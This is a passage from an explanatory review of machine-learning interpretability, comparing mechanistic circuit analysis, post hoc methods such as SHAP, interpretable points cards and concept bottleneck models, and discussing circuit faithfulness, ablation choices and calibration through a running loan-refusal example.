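where x_i is the model's list of activations at layer i and s_i is the list that the explanation predicts. "Add the units and carry the one" is a behaviourally faithful account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, because it also gives 95. It seems to fail the stricter test, since Anthropic's researchers found two parallel paths and no carrying.

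A printout of every multiplication in the network would pass perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that such a printout always exists and proves that a given input produces a given output, but nobody would learn much from it. A useful explanation has to be much shorter, and shortening it involves choices. An auditor who wants a guarantee needs more detail than an engineer who only wants to steer the model. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes in advance that features are directions and that few are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept all this. The description of the network's steps depends partly on who writes it and why, even though the steps themselves are there whatever anyone thinks of them.

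To show that there is something worth describing, they adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were far from true. Similarly, a network that predicts new cases well must have picked up some real structure. If a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer and holds up when she intervenes on them, it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation not to roughly match what the network does.

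The argument's first step is sound but proves little, because even the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves had picked up real structure. The second step depends on how demanding the tests are, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the tests researchers run may be much too weak. They also think the ur-explanation is unique, but in practice several explanations can fit the same evidence.

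Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation as one that concerns the model itself, refers to things that really exist in it, traces causes step by step without gaps, and is open to refutation. Taken literally, this definition excludes some of the field's best-known work. Attribution graphs, for example, have gaps at the frozen attention patterns and the error nodes. The first condition also rules out chains of thought and everything in the decision pathway outside the model. Even a perfect mechanistic explanation of the applicant's score of 0.71 would therefore leave out the cut-off of 0.75. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list this restriction to models among the approach's limits.

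A larger worry is that networks may compute with "alien concepts", which people could not understand however well someone explained them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant. They give no argument for this and leave the question to later work.

### Studying a network like an organism

Philosophers have also defended mechanistic interpretability by comparing it with biology. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, observe that nobody designs the internal organisation of a trained network, so researchers have to discover it, much as physiologists discovered how a heart works. Biologists break a process into smaller functions (decomposition) and find the part that performs each one (localisation). Sometimes they then rebuild the process to check their understanding (recomposition).

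Kästner and Crook's main example is a study of curve detection from the Circuits thread. The researchers examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, by generating pictures that strongly activated each unit. They grouped the units in the first five layers into families by what the units responded to, such as lines or colour contrasts. Then they traced the connections backwards from the units that seemed to detect curves. Early units responded to simple edges, later units combined edges into lines, and even later units combined lines into curves.

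These units might instead have been detecting particular curved objects, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves and found that neither fill nor colour made any difference. One researcher then set the weights of an empty network by hand to carry out the same steps, and its responses closely resembled the original's. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe what it does.

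Kästner and Crook argue that mechanistic interpretability differs from ordinary explainable AI in how researchers combine their methods, not in the methods themselves. Most of the field follows what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, choosing one method for each audience and purpose. A mechanistic study combines many methods, which could include SHAP, to work out how the whole system is organised. They want researchers to continue with both approaches.

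This is a weaker claim than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's. Coordination is a matter of degree, and a team that uses only post hoc methods can also form rival hypotheses and try to refute them. If coordination were the only difference, mechanistic interpretability would be valuable as better-organised research, but it would not offer a new kind of explanation. Kästner and Crook's stronger point is that the coordination is meant to find out how the parts work together.

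Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, asks whether a network has parts in the sense that a mechanistic explanation requires. In the philosophy of biology, a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce something, and on strict accounts a full explanation must include the physical details. A network is mathematical, and the computer that runs it rarely has a physical component for each unit. Rabiza replies that people can explain how a Turing machine (an imaginary computer with a tape and a reading head) calculates by describing its parts, without anyone building one, so an explanation of a network can leave out the hardware too. That seems reasonable when explaining a refused loan, because the decision does not depend on the make of the chip.

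The comparison with biology is not entirely encouraging, since neuroscientists still have no comprehensive account of how the brain works. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful about networks because researchers know every weight, can run any experiment with complete precision, and can design networks to be easier to study. Rabiza suspects that the best researchers can hope for is to explain small, local mechanisms. The curve study supports that suspicion, since its circuit accounts for about 1% of InceptionV1, which has 22 layers and five to six million parameters.

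### Where the real difference lies

The disagreement is easier to settle as four separate questions: when the explanation is produced, what it describes, whether anyone has tested it by intervening on the model, and how much of the model's behaviour it covers.

| Approach | When | What it describes | What researchers change | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | After training | How the output depends on the input variables | Inputs | One decision |
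| Probe | After training | What information the activations contain | Nothing, unless they add an intervention | Many inputs |
| Attribution graph | After training | The computation in a replacement model | Activations in the original | One prompt |
| Curve-detector study | After training | One circuit in the original | Inputs, and the weights of a rebuilt copy | One function, on any image |
| Points card | Before use, by design | The whole model | Nothing, because people can read it | Every decision |

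The points card differs from everything else in its timing. Mechanistic interpretability comes after training, just as SHAP does, so it is literally post hoc. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can answer that the structure was in the network before anyone looked for it. That is true, but the explanation of that structure was still made after training.

Mechanistic explanation does differ in kind from SHAP in what it aims to describe, which is the steps between a model's inputs and its output. SHAP could be perfectly accurate about how the 0.71 depends on income and postcode without containing any information about those steps. If two lenders used models with identical outputs but quite different internal steps, SHAP would give both the same values for a given choice of background data, while a correct mechanistic explanation would be different for each. Existing mechanistic methods achieve this aim only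 partly, since an attribution graph describes a replacement model, but even a flawed description of a network's internal computation differs in kind from a description of its outputs.

Intervention is a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues place interpretability methods on a spectrum from correlation to cause. Behavioural tests establish what a model does, attribution and probing locate the relevant information, and mechanistic analysis shows how the computation produces the behaviour. Methods can move along this spectrum, as when a probe becomes part of a mechanistic analysis because a researcher uses the direction it found to change the decision. Researchers can also apply attribution methods to internal activations instead of inputs. This explains why both camps claim probes and attributions as their own, and why Saphra and Wiegreffe found such different kinds of work called "mechanistic".

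Interventions can add much to what attention maps show. Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads, and early researchers treated maps of what each head attended to as explanations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews tests of this assumption. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Michel and colleagues (2019) removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest average attention did not always matter most. Kadem and Zheng therefore class the maps as post hoc and the removals as mechanistic, although both concern the same heads in the same networks. They add that their categories overlap.

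However, non-mechanistic explanations can also use interventions. The developer who changed the applicant's postcode and reran the model made a valid intervention on an input, whereas a mechanistic researcher changes something inside the network. It is therefore more useful to distinguish explanations by where someone intervenes, which again depends on what the explanation is about.

The two approaches also do not differ consistently in how much of a model's behaviour they cover. An attribution graph covers one prompt, as a SHAP explanation covers one applicant. Some post hoc methods cover a whole model, such as partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes with one variable. Kästner and Crook reserve the word "holistic" for a more ambitious account that describes the complete organisation producing a model's behaviour. No one has produced such an account of a large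 network.

Still, even a partial account of the internal computation can apply to cases nobody has tested. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it, a mistake that ordinary reliability testing had not revealed. A saliency map could highlight the label but would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined the model's internal units found some that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict.

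Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis becomes necessary when somebody needs to know how a model behaves outside the tests or to establish that it lacks some capability. An auditor can use tests to show that a lender's model uses ethnicity, but not to prove that it never does. Mechanistic analysis cannot currently prove this either, because it may find one route to a decision and miss others. Barez and colleagues recommend it as a resource-intensive complement to simpler methods.

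### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her reasoning resembles Afroogh and colleagues' later argument that a stand-in which matched the black box would make it unnecessary. A stand-in that does not match is wrong about some applicants, and nobody can be sure which. A points card avoids this problem because the model is its own explanation.

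Kästner and Crook quote Rudin's complaint that post hoc methods give too little detail about what a black box is doing to argue for looking inside it. Rudin herself concluded instead that the lender should not use the black box at all. Mechanistic interpretability would answer her objection if it could supply the missing detail, but so far it supplies only some of it. Applicants who get a points card can check every step of their own score, while a trace of a language model leaves much of the computation unexplained even when it succeeds.

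Rudin's proposal does not require people to understand everything about a model's origins. A points card can contain a rule that is unfair or that nobody can justify. A simple form also does not guarantee that people can read the model. A card with 4,000 entries would not be transparent in practice, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that very large linear models can be hard to follow, especially when their input variables are correlated.

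### Concept bottleneck models

A points card cannot read a covering letter or a scan. Koh and colleagues (2020) proposed a compromise, the concept bottleneck model, which uses a network for the part that needs one but forces it to report in terms people have chosen. It works in two stages:

$$\hat{c}=g(x),\qquad \hat{y}=f(\hat{c})$$

The network g turns the input x into a short list of scores ĉ, one for each concept that people chose in advance. The second stage, f, computes the output ŷ from those scores alone and can be as simple as a points-based scorecard.

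Suppose a lender lists three concepts for its applicants' letters, and its scorecard computes 0.5 + 0.3 × (steady work) − 0.2 × (problem debts) + 0.1 × (long residence). A network scores one applicant's letter 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0 on these concepts. Her total is 0.5 + 0.06 − 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.64, so the lender refuses her. A clerk notices the 0.2 for steady work and checks the letter, which says she is "between terms". She is a teacher with a permanent contract, so he changes the 0.2 to 1.0. Her total rises to 0.88, and she gets the loan.

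This is an intervention on an activation, like those mechanistic researchers perform, except that nobody had to search for the feature or guess its label. Barez and colleagues accept that one could call these models mechanistic for this reason. The models are also interpretable by design, so they fit two of the three supposed kinds. But people can understand only the second stage. The clerk can see that the network gave steady work a 0.2, but he knows no more about why than he would with any other network.

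The list of concepts causes most of the difficulties. If the list leaves out something that predicts repayment, the second stage cannot use that information and the model becomes less accurate. Concept embedding models recover the accuracy by attaching extra numbers to each concept's score. Barez and colleagues warn that these numbers let information people cannot interpret leak through the bottleneck. In the lender's case, the numbers attached to "long residence" might encode the applicant's district without the clerk knowing. Other variants model how concepts depend on one another, or find the concepts automatically instead of having people list them.

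A fixed list of concepts also limits what people can learn from a model. Barez and colleagues contrast concept bottlenecks with weight-sparse networks, which have restricted connections but learn their own features. They recommend a bottleneck when people already know which concepts matter. Many lenders could write such a list, since they have to decide which considerations are legitimate anyway. Someone looking for an unknown fault would do better with a method that can find features nobody thought of.

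### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful variables. Her advice would be hard to accept if readable models made many more mistakes, because a wrongly refused applicant gains little from understanding the error.

Most recent authors still assume that interpretability involves some loss of performance. Kadem and Zheng say that guaranteed interpretability reduces capability, but add that this is not always so, citing their own earlier work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that readable models may carry an "interpretability tax". Barez and colleagues think the loss depends on the design. A concept bottleneck loses accuracy when its list of concepts is incomplete, and a sparse network loses some as it gets sparser, although they think making the network larger can recover it.

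A lender can test how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using a readable model, which it can't learn from these general statements. If its current model takes three figures from a form, the lender can build a points card, run both on past loans with known outcomes, and count the mistakes each makes. Rudin's rule is that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well, and a lender in this position has little excuse for not checking. Her claim is much less secure for letters and scans, because points cards can't process them and the sparse networks built so far perform well below the best ordinary ones.

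## How far can a mechanistic explanation be trusted?

Anyone can check a points card by adding up the points. A circuit is harder to check because it is a researcher's claim that a small part of a network does a particular job and that the rest hardly matters. Since 2025, several groups have shown that a circuit can pass the usual tests but describe the network poorly, or be one of thousands that pass equally well.

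### The tests for a circuit

Suppose a researcher claims that 40 components of the lender's language model turn a postcode into a refusal. She would want evidence of four properties.

| Property | What it means for the 40 components | How a researcher measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | They produce nearly the same output alone as the whole model does | Replace all other activations and compare the outputs |
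| Completeness | They account for most of the behaviour | Replace their activations and see how much of the behaviour survives |
| Minimality | None of them is surplus | Remove them singly or in groups and see whether the output changes |
| Generalisation | The claim holds for applications she has not used | Repeat the tests on new and reworded applications |

Barez and colleagues define two scores that help with the first two properties:

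$$\text{Sufficiency}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[M(\text{rest replaced})]}{\mathbb{E}[M(\text{intact})]},\qquad \text{Necessity}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[M(\text{circuit replaced})]}{\mathbb{E}[M(\text{intact})]}$$

Suppose "refuse" beats "approve" by an average margin of 2.0 on refused applications. If the margin is 1.8 when only the circuit's 40 components work normally, their sufficiency is 0.9. If it is 0.5 when everything except those components works normally, their necessity is 0.75. The circuit can produce nearly all of the margin alone, but the rest of the model can produce a quarter of it without the circuit, so the explanation is incomplete. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of randomly chosen sets of 40 components. They also suggest counting the share of inputs on which the circuit has a meaningful effect, since a good average can hide applications to which the explanation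 doesn't apply.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates the several meanings of minimality with a toy network. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six parts. Part 1 copies the second input. Parts 2 and 3 both copy the first. Parts 4 and 5 are both 1 when the inputs differ, and part 6 is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of parts are 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals the second input.

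| Circuit | Sense in which it is minimal | What could still go |
|---|---|---|
| All six parts | Removing part 1 breaks it | Part 6 |
| Parts 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 2 and 3 together |
| Parts 2 and 4 | Removing any part or group breaks it | Nothing, although part 1 alone would also work |
| Part 1 | No smaller circuit works | Nothing |

A search that removes one part at a time would discard part 6 and stop there, because removing any of the remaining five changes the output. A better search might find part 1 alone, or parts 2 and 4. These two circuits share no parts, yet both reproduce the network's output exactly, and neither contains an unnecessary part.

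### Why the score depends on the ablation

To run a circuit on its own, researchers must replace the activations outside it. They can use zeros, the average activations over many prompts, or the activations from one other prompt (resampling). Each choice can disturb the circuit. Suppose a component outside the circuit has an activation of about 5 on every application, and the circuit relies on that value. Setting it to zero runs the circuit under conditions that never occur. Resampling supplies realistic values, but they come from a different application and may be inconsistent with the one being explained.

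The usual faithfulness score compares the circuit's output with the model's:

$$F_a(S)=-\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

For a prompt x, p_M is the model's probability for each possible answer, and p_{S,a} is the corresponding probabilities from circuit S under ablation a. D_KL measures the gap between the two and is zero when they match, so a score closer to zero is better.

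Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score identifies the better of two circuits. They took circuits that earlier researchers had identified in language models and swapped some components for others to make many circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the model's own answer on 100 new prompts. For one task about years, they measured how often it gave an acceptable answer instead. They call it misranking when the score ranks a circuit above one that does better on the new prompts. The table shows how often this happened in comparisons between altered circuits.

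| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Complete a span of years with a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Complete the documentation of a Python function | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Complete an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the task about years, choosing between circuits by their faithfulness under zero ablation was worse than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the preferred circuit did 25.5 percentage points worse on average than the other. No ablation method is always the worst, since mean ablation did worse than zero ablation on the first task.

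The altered circuits were artificial, so Geng and colleagues also compared circuits from four automated search methods. With resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Two other common scores misranked a similar share of pairs. A better search would not help in these cases, because the method had already found the better circuit and a researcher relying on the score would reject it.

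Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion", in which the replaced activations change the conditions in which the circuit works. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the original activations without altering either circuit. In 96 cases, the score then ranked the better circuit higher, both on new prompts and on those used to find the repair. In 60 cases, they needed to restore only about 5% of the eligible groups of connections. This is good evidence that the ablation contributed to those errors. But their search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result doesn't show that almost any restoration would work.

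Their test is also imperfect. They measured the circuits' answers on new prompts with resampling, which distorts the context too, and a circuit can give the same answers as the model by a different method. Some of the misranking with resampling may also occur because the score compares probabilities while the test counts matching answers. A tiny change in probability can flip a close answer, while a large change can leave a clear answer the same. That mismatch can't explain gaps of 25 points. The problem also affects unaltered circuits, as the published circuit for the Python task gave the model's answer on only 34% of new prompts.

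### When another part takes over

Networks often have more than one route to the same output. If a researcher removes one route, another may compensate. Researchers call this compensation the hydra effect, and it may lead them to conclude wrongly that the part they removed was irrelevant.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the smallest possible case, which fits the loan example. Suppose two parts of the model, A and B, each become active when an applicant lives in a certain district, and the model refuses her if either is active. Removing only one part changes no decisions, because the other still triggers every refusal. Tested one at a time, both parts have a necessity of zero, although together they cause every refusal.

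Running each part on its own gives the opposite impression. A and B each reproduce every decision alone, so both are perfectly faithful circuits. Both are also as small as possible, and they are interchangeable, so neither can be preferred for its simplicity. The way to separate the candidate explanations is to force a part on for an applicant who lives elsewhere.

| Proposed circuit | Reproduces the decisions | Predicts what happens when A is forced on | Predicts what happens when B is forced on |
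|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the third circuit passes every test. This was easy to arrange because there were only two parts and the researcher knew what both did. In a large network, the spare route may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which intervention would reveal it. So if an auditor switches off a feature for ethnicity and the decisions stay the same, that doesn't show that the model ignores ethnicity.

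### Thousands of circuits for one small task

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria for mechanistic explanations pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit.

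In one study, researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. To work out what each circuit did, they then interpreted each of its units as a logic gate (such as AND or OR) whose values matched the unit's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for it. They tested each match by its interchange intervention accuracy. To measure this, a researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and records how often the two still give the same output. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, matching the network in a total of 159 different ways.

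Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

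These networks are tiny, and the counts may exaggerate the disagreement. Circuits did not have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by an unnecessary connection. Méloux and colleagues reply that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and that it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it used one more unit. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the earlier layers, so the total for the whole network is unknown, but the result suggests that greater size alone won't solve the problem.

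Ayonrinde and Jaburi may still be right that a network already contains one true explanation, because the network does perform one particular series of steps. But to find it, researchers need evidence that rules out competing explanations. If two circuits reproduce a lender's refusals equally well, one using the applicant's debts and the other her district, the lender has no mechanistic grounds for giving either as the reason in her refusal letter.

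### Explaining an untrained network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran a standard analysis. Areas of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to human emotions. The analysis had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some points looked active by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem in a deeper form. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so there is no learned mechanism in it to find. Yet other researchers have found apparently interpretable features in random networks with sparse autoencoders, and have matched algorithms to such networks by intervening on them. The paper proposes running every analysis on randomised copies of the network as well, to see whether they give results just as good:

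$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random copies that score at least as well}\}}{B+1}$$

B is the number of random copies. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The copies needn't take much compute, because researchers can randomise a single layer instead of the whole network.

The paper applies this test to probes, the simple classifiers that detect information in activations, using 100 random copies in each experiment. In the first experiment, probes used the activations of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but their results could not be statistically distinguished from those on the random copies. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

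The third experiment repeated a well-known test of whether language models contain a map of the world. Probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model. They explained about 45% of the variation before the text passed through any layers, and about 38% after it passed through random ones. Probes did slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. So the model learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

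Random networks do well on these tests because much of the information is already in the text and survives the random arithmetic. If a probe found the applicant's postcode in the lender's model, it would probably find it in an untrained copy too, since the postcode is on the form. Comparing the model with random copies rules out such false discoveries. It can't help choose between several explanations that fit a trained network equally well, so the paper calls it a low bar.

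### Are the features real?

Circuit tracing depends on a dictionary of features, so faults in the dictionary carry over to the circuit. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data often share fewer than half their features if training starts from different random numbers. Rare or specialised features tend to vary more than common, clear ones, which is a particular worry for individual decisions because they may well depend on something unusual about the applicant.

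A sparse autoencoder assumes that activations come from a hidden dictionary:

$$h=D^{*}z^{*}+\epsilon$$

D* contains the true features (if any exist), z* gives how active each one is, and ε is noise. Training can recover D* reliably when the features' directions are nearly at right angles. When many directions are similar, as is probably unavoidable in language models, different combinations of features can produce the same activations, so the autoencoder finds one of many workable dictionaries.

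Even a stable feature may not mean what its label suggests. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features, so a specific feature can absorb part of a general one. In one example, a feature for words that start with S stayed inactive on "short" because a feature for "short" was active instead. In a lender's model, a "heavy debt" feature might similarly stay inactive when a letter mentions a payday loan, and an auditor who relied on that feature would conclude that debt had played no part.

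Researchers can detect this fault with a probe trained on labelled examples of the concept. If the probe responds and the feature doesn't, another feature has probably absorbed it. Someone who already knows which concept to look for may do better to use the probe from the start. Barez and colleagues say such supervised methods may be more reliable, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view in 2025, after simple probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. But a probe detects only the concept it was trained on, so it can't replace a sparse autoencoder for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

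One possible remedy is to change the model itself. Barez and colleagues describe recent work in which researchers train a language model together with its autoencoder and force the features' directions apart, so that each set of activations has only one description. Others question whether researchers need a dictionary. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata claimed that most individual neurons have one main meaning, though Neel Nanda doubted that this gives a complete account. This doubt matters to a refused applicant because the decision to refuse her could depend on one of a neuron's other meanings.

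### Networks with known answers

These methods are easier to judge on models whose circuits are already known. InterpBench is a set of small transformers that researchers trained to contain specified circuits. In the ten InterpBench tasks that Geng and colleagues used, the known circuits matched the models' answers on 97% to 100% of new prompts.

Such benchmarks can reveal large differences between methods. On one task, circuits found by a search method called EAP matched the model's answers only 26% of the time on average, while those found by a refined version, EAP-IG, always matched. Benchmarks can also show that a scoring method is unreliable. On another task, with ablated values set to zero, an altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the known one in 72% of comparisons. Those higher-scoring altered circuits were 61 percentage points worse on average.

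A good result on a benchmark may not hold for ordinary models. Among circuits from the four search methods, the score misranked 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on ordinary language models, with resampling used in both cases. The tasks also differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives little reason to expect ordinary models to be easier.

### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues take a different approach and prove that a circuit is faithful. Most tests compare the circuit with the network on a sample of inputs, and the two may diverge on an input that nobody tried. Hadad and colleagues require them to agree on every input z within a small distance ε of a real one, x:

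$$\lvert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rvert\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \lVert z-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

Here f_C is the circuit's output, f_G is the whole network's output, and δ is the largest difference allowed between them. For the loan, such a proof might show that the circuit's score stays within 0.02 of the model's for every income between £29,000 and £31,000. The researchers join the circuit and the network into one larger network with shared inputs, then use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on what a network can output. To find the circuit, they start with the whole network and try removing one part at a time, leaving a part out only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee.

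They tested this on four image networks and compared the results with those of an ordinary search, which checks only sampled images. Each part was either a single neuron or a filter, a unit that detects one small pattern anywhere in an image.

| Task | Parts in the network | Ordinary circuits that met the guarantee | Average time to find a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
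| Reading handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second. The proven circuits all met the guarantee by construction and were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons for the digits, compared with 12.6 for circuits from the ordinary search. A second kind of proof addresses the choice of ablation by covering a range of replacement activations. Circuits found by replacing activations with zeros or averages met this second guarantee in only 33% to 63% of cases.

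The networks are tiny. The one for digits has 10,479 parameters, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve. A lender might already be able to use it on a small network that calculates a score from three figures on a form, though a points card would probably be enough for that task.

Proving that a circuit is faithful also doesn't prove that it's the only faithful one. In the toy network with six parts, part 1 alone would pass verification, and so would parts 2 and 4 together. And a verifier can't prove that a researcher has labeled a circuit correctly.

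### What a partial finding can support

Many researchers take the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model, even if another explanation would do equally well. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

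*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also favours a pragmatic approach, provided that researchers decide in advance what they want to explain, compare their findings with those from randomised copies of the model, and report their uncertainty. If several circuits fit, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their software happened to return. Without these checks, even an explanation chosen for its usefulness may be spurious.

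Whether a partial finding is enough for the refused applicant depends on what she wants to prove. Suppose that, as in the earlier trace, patching the "high-default district" features turns the refusal into an approval. That is evidence of a route from her postcode to the decision, however many other circuits would also reproduce the refusal. She could use it to challenge a lender that denies using postcodes at all. But the experiment can't show that postcode was the only reason, or that the model would have treated her fairly without it, because other routes may exist.

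Even the first claim needs care, because an intervention that pushes activations far outside their normal range can trigger a pathway the model doesn't use for real applications. The researcher should therefore check that the patched activations resemble those that real applications produce.

### Faults that post hoc methods share

Many of these problems also affect LIME, SHAP and saliency maps.

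| Fault | In post hoc methods | In mechanistic methods |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic test conditions | SHAP can combine one applicant's income with another's postcode | Ablation can combine one prompt's activations with another's |
| Arbitrary settings | The width of LIME's neighbourhood changes the explanation | The ablation and the random starting point change the circuit or the features |
| Several explanations fit | Correlated input variables can share the credit in different ways | Different circuits can reproduce the same output |
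| Plausible results from random networks | Some saliency maps still show the outline of the object | Probes and sparse autoencoders still find apparent concepts |

Mechanistic explanations therefore still need the checks that post hoc methods require. In one respect they need more checking, because a network has far more internal components than input variables, so far more explanations could fit by chance.

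But these problems have different causes and remedies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the trouble with attributions and probes mainly to underspecification, meaning the data fit many explanations. The remedy is to allow only simpler or more restricted explanations. The paper attributes the trouble with circuits mainly to overdetermination, meaning the network really does contain several routes to the same output. In that case the remedy is more varied interventions, such as forcing A and B on in turn. Each further intervention can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, and someone who can see only inputs and outputs has no equivalent way to narrow it.

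## How can uncertainty about a decision and its explanation be communicated?

Suppose a lender has traced one route from an applicant's postcode to her refusal but can't rule out others. The lender should tell her how far to trust that explanation. That is separate from how far she can trust the model's score of 0.71, which she may also want to know.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The score already expresses uncertainty, since it means that about 71 in 100 people like her would repay. Two applicants with identical forms can differ in whether they repay, because one may lose her job a month after the money arrives. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Data on more past loans would not remove it. The lender could reduce it only by recording something else that predicts repayment, such as whether she has a permanent contract.

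Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because it estimates her chance of repaying at 0.71, below its cut-off of 0.75. If the estimate is based on 10,000 similar borrowers, of whom 7,100 repaid, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.70 to 0.72, clearly below the cut-off. If it is based on only seven similar borrowers, of whom five repaid, the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.96. The lender would send the same refusal in both cases, although in the second it has almost no evidence that her chance of repaying is below the cut-off.

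A neural network doesn't count similar borrowers, so developers often train several networks from different random weights and compare their scores. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p\,(1-p)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Here p is one network's score and p̄ is the average over all of them. If every network gives 0.71, the last term is zero and the method finds only aleatoric uncertainty. If half give 0.51 and half give 0.91, the average is still 0.71 and the total is 0.206 as before, but 0.040 of it now comes from disagreement between the networks. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where equally good models would decide the same person's case differently. The method misses uncertainty from gaps that all the networks share, for example because they were trained on the same incomplete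 records.

Uncertainty about the explanation is separate from both. The lender could know her chance of repaying almost exactly and still be wrong about why the model gave her 0.71.

A careless message can confuse all three. The lender expects her to repay, but refused her because it requires a higher probability of repayment. "Refused, 71% confidence" wrongly suggests that the lender is fairly sure she would default.

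### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it makes 100 decisions at 80% confidence and 65 of them turn out to be right. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Suppose it makes another 100 at 60% confidence, and 60 are right, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each group b by its share of the N decisions:

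$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b-\text{stated confidence}_b\bigr|$$

For these 200 decisions it is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0 = 0.075.

If 85% of borrowers repay, a model that gives every applicant a 0.85 chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. So besides calibration, researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

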